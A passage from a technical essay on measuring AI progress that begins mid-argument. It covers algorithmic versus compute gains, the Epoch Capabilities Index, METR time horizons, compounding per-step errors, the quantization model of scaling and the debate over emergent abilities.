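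This contradicts Ord on the biggest single improvement of the period, but Ord's description is accurate for most of the later ones. A modern Transformer and one without its post-2017 components had nearly identical scaling exponents. The curves Ord criticises come from Transformers, so their poor returns already include the Transformer's advantage.

That creates a problem for the 12-fold calculation. Steven Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the compute levels of 2025 than at those of 2018, the usual method would count this as a further tenfold of algorithmic progress after 2018, about 40% a year, even though there was none. Multiplying compute by that gain and then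 applying the Transformer's own exponent counts the improvement twice.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency therefore means little unless the method used as the baseline is stated.

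The Chinchilla exponent should be combined with the gain over earlier Transformers at the same scale, and the speedrun is the closest available measure of that gain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates the gain at about 1.6 times a year with data held fixed, or 2.2 times counting better data and better use of data. With compute growing fivefold a year, the reducible loss should fall by 27% to 31% a year, slightly less than the 32% calculated from Ord's inputs.

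The exact numbers are open to doubt. The LSTM runs in the 2025 experiments used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain above 20,000×, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to the fitted exponents.

The list of changes that help more at scale may also be too short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with compute. They disagree on its size, with one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined this design with other changes in its V3 model. V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.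 According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the changes that helped V3 most were ones that work best at scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, compute and algorithms aren't independent inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The truth is probably less extreme, but if the two inputs are linked, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. A forecast that changed only the factor of five would then be too optimistic.

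### Gains that are easy to count twice

Better data is the most common case. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer text collections were worth 12.0× over six years and newer model designs 3.7×. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that, for this reason, the gains left over after accounting for compute should not all be called "algorithmic progress". Listing data as a separate input while also using the threefold yearly figure counts part of the data twice. Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains is also wrong, because the product is 44×, while moving to the newest design and data together was worth only about 15×.

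In an example from Byrnes, a lab uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the connections between them reduce this to 40%. Its engineers get it back to 60% and might well report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who multiplies this by the growth in the number of chips will overestimate the total gain, because the lab is only as efficient as it was before it expanded.

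Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied on this kind of counting when he guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models, and critics dispute the estimate. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* finds a gain of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, among openly documented models trained without distillation or synthetic data. But this gain was measured on a benchmark, and Byrnes agrees that carefully chosen data can raise benchmark scores a great deal.

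Byrnes also divides a gain into factors that don't overlap. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks and costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly attributes 6× of the saving to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to software tuned to the chips and 8× to better data. These factors are guesses, but they must multiply to 600, so raising one means lowering another.

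### Uneven growth since GPT-4

The fivefold growth in training compute is an average, and in 2024 and 2025 some laboratories fell well behind it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed in May 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 was roughly on trend. Other companies had apparently released nothing with much more compute than GPT-4, except GPT-4.5, which OpenAI was about to withdraw. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this was because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. Compute for reinforcement learning was rising quickly, but from a low base, so it could multiply many times without adding much to the total.

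Algorithmic work shifted in the same direction. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* estimates overall algorithmic progress in this period at about 4.5x a year, but somewhat below 3x when measured by loss alone. The two estimates differ because companies were putting more effort into reinforcement learning and data that improves performance on tasks.

A single growth rate for effective compute hides this change, which greatly affects the loss. A laboratory that holds its pretraining compute flat for a year and improves its algorithms 1.6-fold should expect the reducible loss to fall by about 7%, compared with 27% if it also used five times the compute. Its models may still become much more useful during that year.

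## Choosing a measure of capability

Compute and money have natural units, such as operations and dollars, but capability doesn't. The same progress can seem to slow down, hold steady or speed up, depending on the scale used to measure it.

### The same models on three scales

The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks in a test that a model gets right. Scores can't exceed 100%, so if models keep improving on a fixed test, the yearly gains must eventually shrink.

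Log-odds have no such limit. The odds are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 in this case. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whether the model starts from 10% or 90%.

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

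Suppose a developer tests its models on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the odds of success triple every year. Suppose also that a model's odds halve each time task length doubles.

| Year | Odds of success | Score | Points gained | Log-odds | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.1 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 2.2 | 9 hours |
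| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.3 | 27 hours |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 81 hours |

Progress has nearly stopped by year 4 when measured in percentages, but it continues at a constant rate when measured in log-odds. The models gain 54 hours in the last year, twice the total they had reached by the start of that year.

The best scale depends on the use. Someone who uses a model for one task at a time would hardly notice the change from 96.4% to 98.8%. But suppose a job consists of 20 such tasks and fails if any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing the job is 12% in year 2, 48% in year 3 and 78% in year 4. Over those two years, small gains in the success rate on single tasks turn a model that usually fails at this job into one that usually succeeds.

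Log-odds can also mislead if the test is flawed. If 3% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, which caps its log-odds at about 3.5. Guessing similarly distorts the bottom of the scale. For one test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both problems by subtracting the guessing rate from the score, then dividing the result by the highest possible score minus the guessing rate. On a flawless test with four options per question, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

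### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test is useful for only a few years, between the time when models fail nearly all of it and the time when they pass nearly all of it. The ECI joins many tests together using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

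Nobody knows C, D or a in advance, so a program looks for the combination of values that best reproduces all the known scores. We can then compare two models even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

The fit doesn't determine a zero point or a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a score of 150 doesn't mean "15% more capable" than 130. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a drawback of combining many benchmarks, since the index has no outside unit to make it easy to interpret.

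These are some of the record scores that Epoch AI lists:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

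The record score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4 and by 20 in the next 14 months. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is so wide that the first gain could be anywhere from 0 to 9 points. The fitted lines are more reliable, and they rise by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year since.

The second line shows no further break in the first half of 2026. However, METR estimated that recent progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

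### Time horizon

METR starts by timing people. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has 228 tasks, and for 29% of them an expert's figure stands in for a measured time. Each AI model then tries the tasks repeatedly on its own, and METR fits the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

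where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The model's ability is α, and β is the log-odds it loses each time tasks double in length. At the 50% horizon the right-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

This formula explains why the ECI tends to rise in a straight line while the time horizon tends to rise exponentially. If β stays the same and α rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon grows by a fixed factor each year. The same progress can therefore look gradual on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons.

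GPT-4's estimated horizon of four minutes means that it completes about half of the software tasks that take a person four minutes. The method ignores how long the AI itself takes. The model is not dependable on tasks of that length, and its horizon is shorter at higher success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so in the invented example the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon.

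The 80% figure also comes from the fitted curve rather than a separate measurement. METR explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its extra successes flatten the whole curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

METR's original study, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Later fits that focus on recent models show faster growth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), written after METR's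 update of 20 November 2026, cites a report by The Information that gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

### Testing for an acceleration

A faster recent trend could be a real change or a lucky run of models. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. It fitted eight curves to each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

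A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to only the early data, measured the error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

The pair of lines did best on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study is good evidence of an acceleration but can't determine the growth rate. This seriously limits forecasting, because a straight line and a hyperbola can both match past data yet give completely different forecasts for the next three years.

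WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted the data best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, which might explain the result. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real change. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

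Another possible explanation for the break is the changing mix of benchmarks. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. As these tests enter an index, what the index measures shifts towards those skills, and reasoning models pull ahead faster than they would have on the old mix. Item response theory allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and sharpness, but it assumes that they all follow the same S-shaped curve and measure one underlying ability. If those assumptions are wrong, part of the acceleration might come from the change in tests. The straight line on WeirdML V2 is compatible with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

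### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Critics raise a more basic objection to all of these measures. They argue that test results can rank models but can't provide a scale on which every step represents the same amount of capability. Without such a scale, we can't say that one advance is twice as large as another or that progress is accelerating.

Doublings of the time horizon are a more sensible measure of capability gains than hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The update amounts to about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

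But if we prefer doublings because they give a sensible answer, we are relying on the intuition that the measurement was supposed to replace. The exponential may also come from people rather than from AI. A problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take them many times as long as one within it, so the time humans need may grow exponentially with difficulty. Steady progress by AI through harder problems would then look exponential when measured in human hours.

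Nguyen and Fithian found that even doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard to achieve. They reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, while the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates did better than the standard ones on all 12 of their held-out tests. They don't dispute the exponential trend, because release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons.

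Some conclusions hold even if a one-point gain represents different amounts of progress at different places on the scale. GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 on the ECI, close to o1-mini from five months earlier and well below o1 from two months earlier. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would still leave reasoning models ahead, because the order wouldn't change. Similarly, a forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate requires only that the trend continue.

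Unless a scale is named, the objection counts equally against saying that capability "is growing exponentially" and saying that scaling has weak returns. If the models in the first table used ten times as much compute each year, the return on each tenfold increase would be falling when measured in percentages, constant in log-odds and rising in hours.

### Has the S-curve already turned?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from 19 November 2025. Growth on the curve slows after 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

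That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves and measured the errors on the same scale, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 150 minutes counts far more than a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their aim was to show that the forecasts are fragile.

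Later measurements contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. The best models had horizons of less than two hours in June 2025, so a turning point then would put the ceiling below four hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of about five hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. According to Faisal, by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

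Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies a base model's ability by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In this model, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the boost was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The model matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it has lasted longer than the first. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is evidence against it, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

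Their broader argument is harder to test. Several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and past data can't show whether the next one will come in time.

### Doubling times are firmer than horizons

The horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, and those times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no person completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

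Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date for reaching any given horizon by about five months. That could matter to a company planning next year's products but makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one bias that could change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short for a typical engineer. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

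The choice of tasks is another source of error. *How to game the METR plot* argued in December 2025 that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning projects, which companies were already training their models to do. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

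### Why measurement is getting harder

The larger suite soon had too few hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by Understanding AI.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing four people on a one-week task takes about a month of expert labour, and some of them may fail the task. An index such as the ECI avoids this cost because it doesn't require timing people.

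METR responded with a new suite and an index, the MCI. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

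Both measures can therefore overstate how well models do ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only mean that real work is messier than test tasks, and would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period,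 but if the slower growth continues, the benchmark trend overstates both how long the horizons are for useful work and how fast they are growing.

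## Linking prediction error to what a model can do

By the estimates above, a year of progress in pretraining lowers the reducible loss by 27% to 31%, while METR's time horizon has grown at least threefold a year. A small fall in error can produce a large gain in ability in several ways. The simplest is that errors compound over a long task.

### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a task has t steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the model finishes with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

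H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The accuracy gains shrink from 9 points to 0.9 and then 0.09, but each one makes the tasks a model can complete half the time about ten times longer. When errors are rare, this task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

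Loss compounds in the same way, because it is an average of negative logarithms of probabilities. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, 100 tokens long. The chance that the model writes it is e^(−100L), where L is the model's average loss on those tokens. If L falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the chance rises from 0.7% to 37%. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law predicts the same 0.04 fall in total loss for 70 times GPT-4's compute, and a fall that small would be barely visible on a loss curve. However, the law describes average loss over all kinds of text, and the loss on a particular answer may fall by more or less.

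### Why models fail at long, simple tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this is why short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it is given one word and has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

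The team tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, went wrong within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew. The team tested at most four sizes per family, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

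A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen during the task. One cause was the growing length of the conversation. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may be because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, so size solved the problem of length, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

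Qwen3 models that think before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four when it answered directly, while R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, did over 100. With a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If every addition was equally reliable, GPT-5 got 99.99% of individual additions right and Claude-4 Sonnet 99.95%, a difference that a test of single additions would hardly detect.

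Keeping a running total is far simpler than most real work, where there may be several good plans and chances to undo mistakes. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's data. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter.

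In this model, halving the failure rate doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, which explains why they have grown at the same rate. The model also predicts that horizons are much shorter at high reliability, with the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does.

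Horizons have grown faster than compounding alone can explain. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a year of pretraining progress would lengthen the horizon only about 1.4-fold. The 3.3-fold yearly growth METR first reported requires the failure rate to fall by 70% a year. The skills METR tests must therefore have improved much faster than text prediction in general, perhaps because of training after pretraining.

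One objection to the half-life model is that steps aren't independent. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, the researcher Cozmin Ududec showed that errors compound even without independence. If every step is necessary, the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. Independence and a constant error rate are needed only for the simple exponential shape. Ududec built a more flexible model on this basis, which explained patterns across AI models that METR's curve had missed, but not the patterns across tasks.

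Self-correction is a more serious objection, because a mistake that an agent can repair doesn't ruin the task. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%. It can then complete a 693-step task half the time, whereas without self-correction it could do so only for a 69-step task. This improvement could happen without any change in its pretraining loss.

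People may benefit from this already. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord pointed out that combining the results of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate. The new evidence was a fit to METR's data of the curve

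success rate = e^(−(t/c)ᵏ)

where t is the task's length in human time and c sets the overall failure rate. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20% but shortens the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3.

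*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task. If an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and never fails on the other half, its overall success rate is 75% at one hour, 62.5% at two and 56.3% at three. The failure rate seems to fall from 25% an hour to 17% and then 10%, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

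Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling rate, and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. But this analysis assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was false in a controlled test. Qwen3-8B got 24 linked calculations right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain most of the difference. A second model showed a bigger drop.

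These disputes make little difference to the 50% horizon, which METR estimates from tasks of about that length, but they matter much more for work that requires 99% reliability. Ord notes that METR's curve and the curve with k fit the data almost equally well, yet one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other.

### One average, many skills

Loss can also hide progress because it averages over a huge number of skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that language models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, with text requiring the kth most common skill at a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

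Suppose a model has learned the first n skills, and each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. The reducible loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

reducible loss ∝ Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k > n, ≈ n^−α/α

This is a power law in the number of skills, n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

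Data can also limit how many skills a model learns. If it needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it can learn only the skills that appear at least that often in its D tokens of training text. The number of skills it learns, n, is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In both cases, the loss curve is smooth because it adds up thousands of sudden improvements.

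If this theory is right, the returns to scale look much better when measured in skills. With enough data, doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills, even though each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. The later skills lower the loss less because they are rarer in text, but they are not necessarily less valuable. A skill that matters for one token in a million has almost no effect on the loss, but it could be what a biochemist needs, or it could be useless trivia. A flattening loss curve is therefore compatible with rapid gains in useful ability, but doesn't prove them.

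The theory works well in an artificial setting. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. In each version, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-digit string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual versions suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

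The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but the loss on most tokens dropped at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several skills, but they acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters seemed to matter for predicting them. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

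The sizes of these groups are consistent with the theory but provide only a weak test of it. They declined with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the 1.08 implied by the loss curve. That puts α anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from five times as many skills to more than 30 million times as many.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Repeating the same text adds no examples of the rare skills missing from it.

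### The dispute over sudden abilities

If models learn skills one at a time, scores on a test of a single skill should jump at some scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of apparent examples in 2022, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault, but Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later succeeded with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

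*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises faster and faster, from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

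The 2022 paper had already found that, on six emergent tasks, loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores hadn't started to rise. But it also pointed out that strict scoring of long answers couldn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because they appeared on multiple-choice tests too.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice exams. It measured, among other things, the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually even while the model keeps choosing the wrong one. But this probability started to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. Scoring therefore explains some sudden abilities but probably not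 all.

Even a jump caused by the way answers are scored can matter to users. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so the model becomes useful only when all five are usually correct. Knowing that scoring caused the jump matters more for forecasting, because a measure that improves smoothly can help forecasters anticipate the jump.

### Predicting test scores from loss

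If loss determined ability, a forecaster could predict loss from compute and then use it to predict the test score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

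Small changes in the set-up could affect how regularly scores improved. Scores on one test of common sense went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity also came from comparing models whose losses were too similar. One reading test showed a trend only when the models covered a wider range of losses.

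The link between loss and ability also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores on a question-answering test at a higher loss than the C4 models did, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. This is a reason for caution about tying abilities to particular losses, as OpenAI has since done.

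Loss is a better guide to what a model can do when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text and reaching the same loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But how loss relates to score varies greatly from task to task, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) stresses that different training data can produce different scores for the same compute. Better data have been a major source of progress, so the data seldom stay the same. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing two experiments in one laboratory than for comparing models released years apart.

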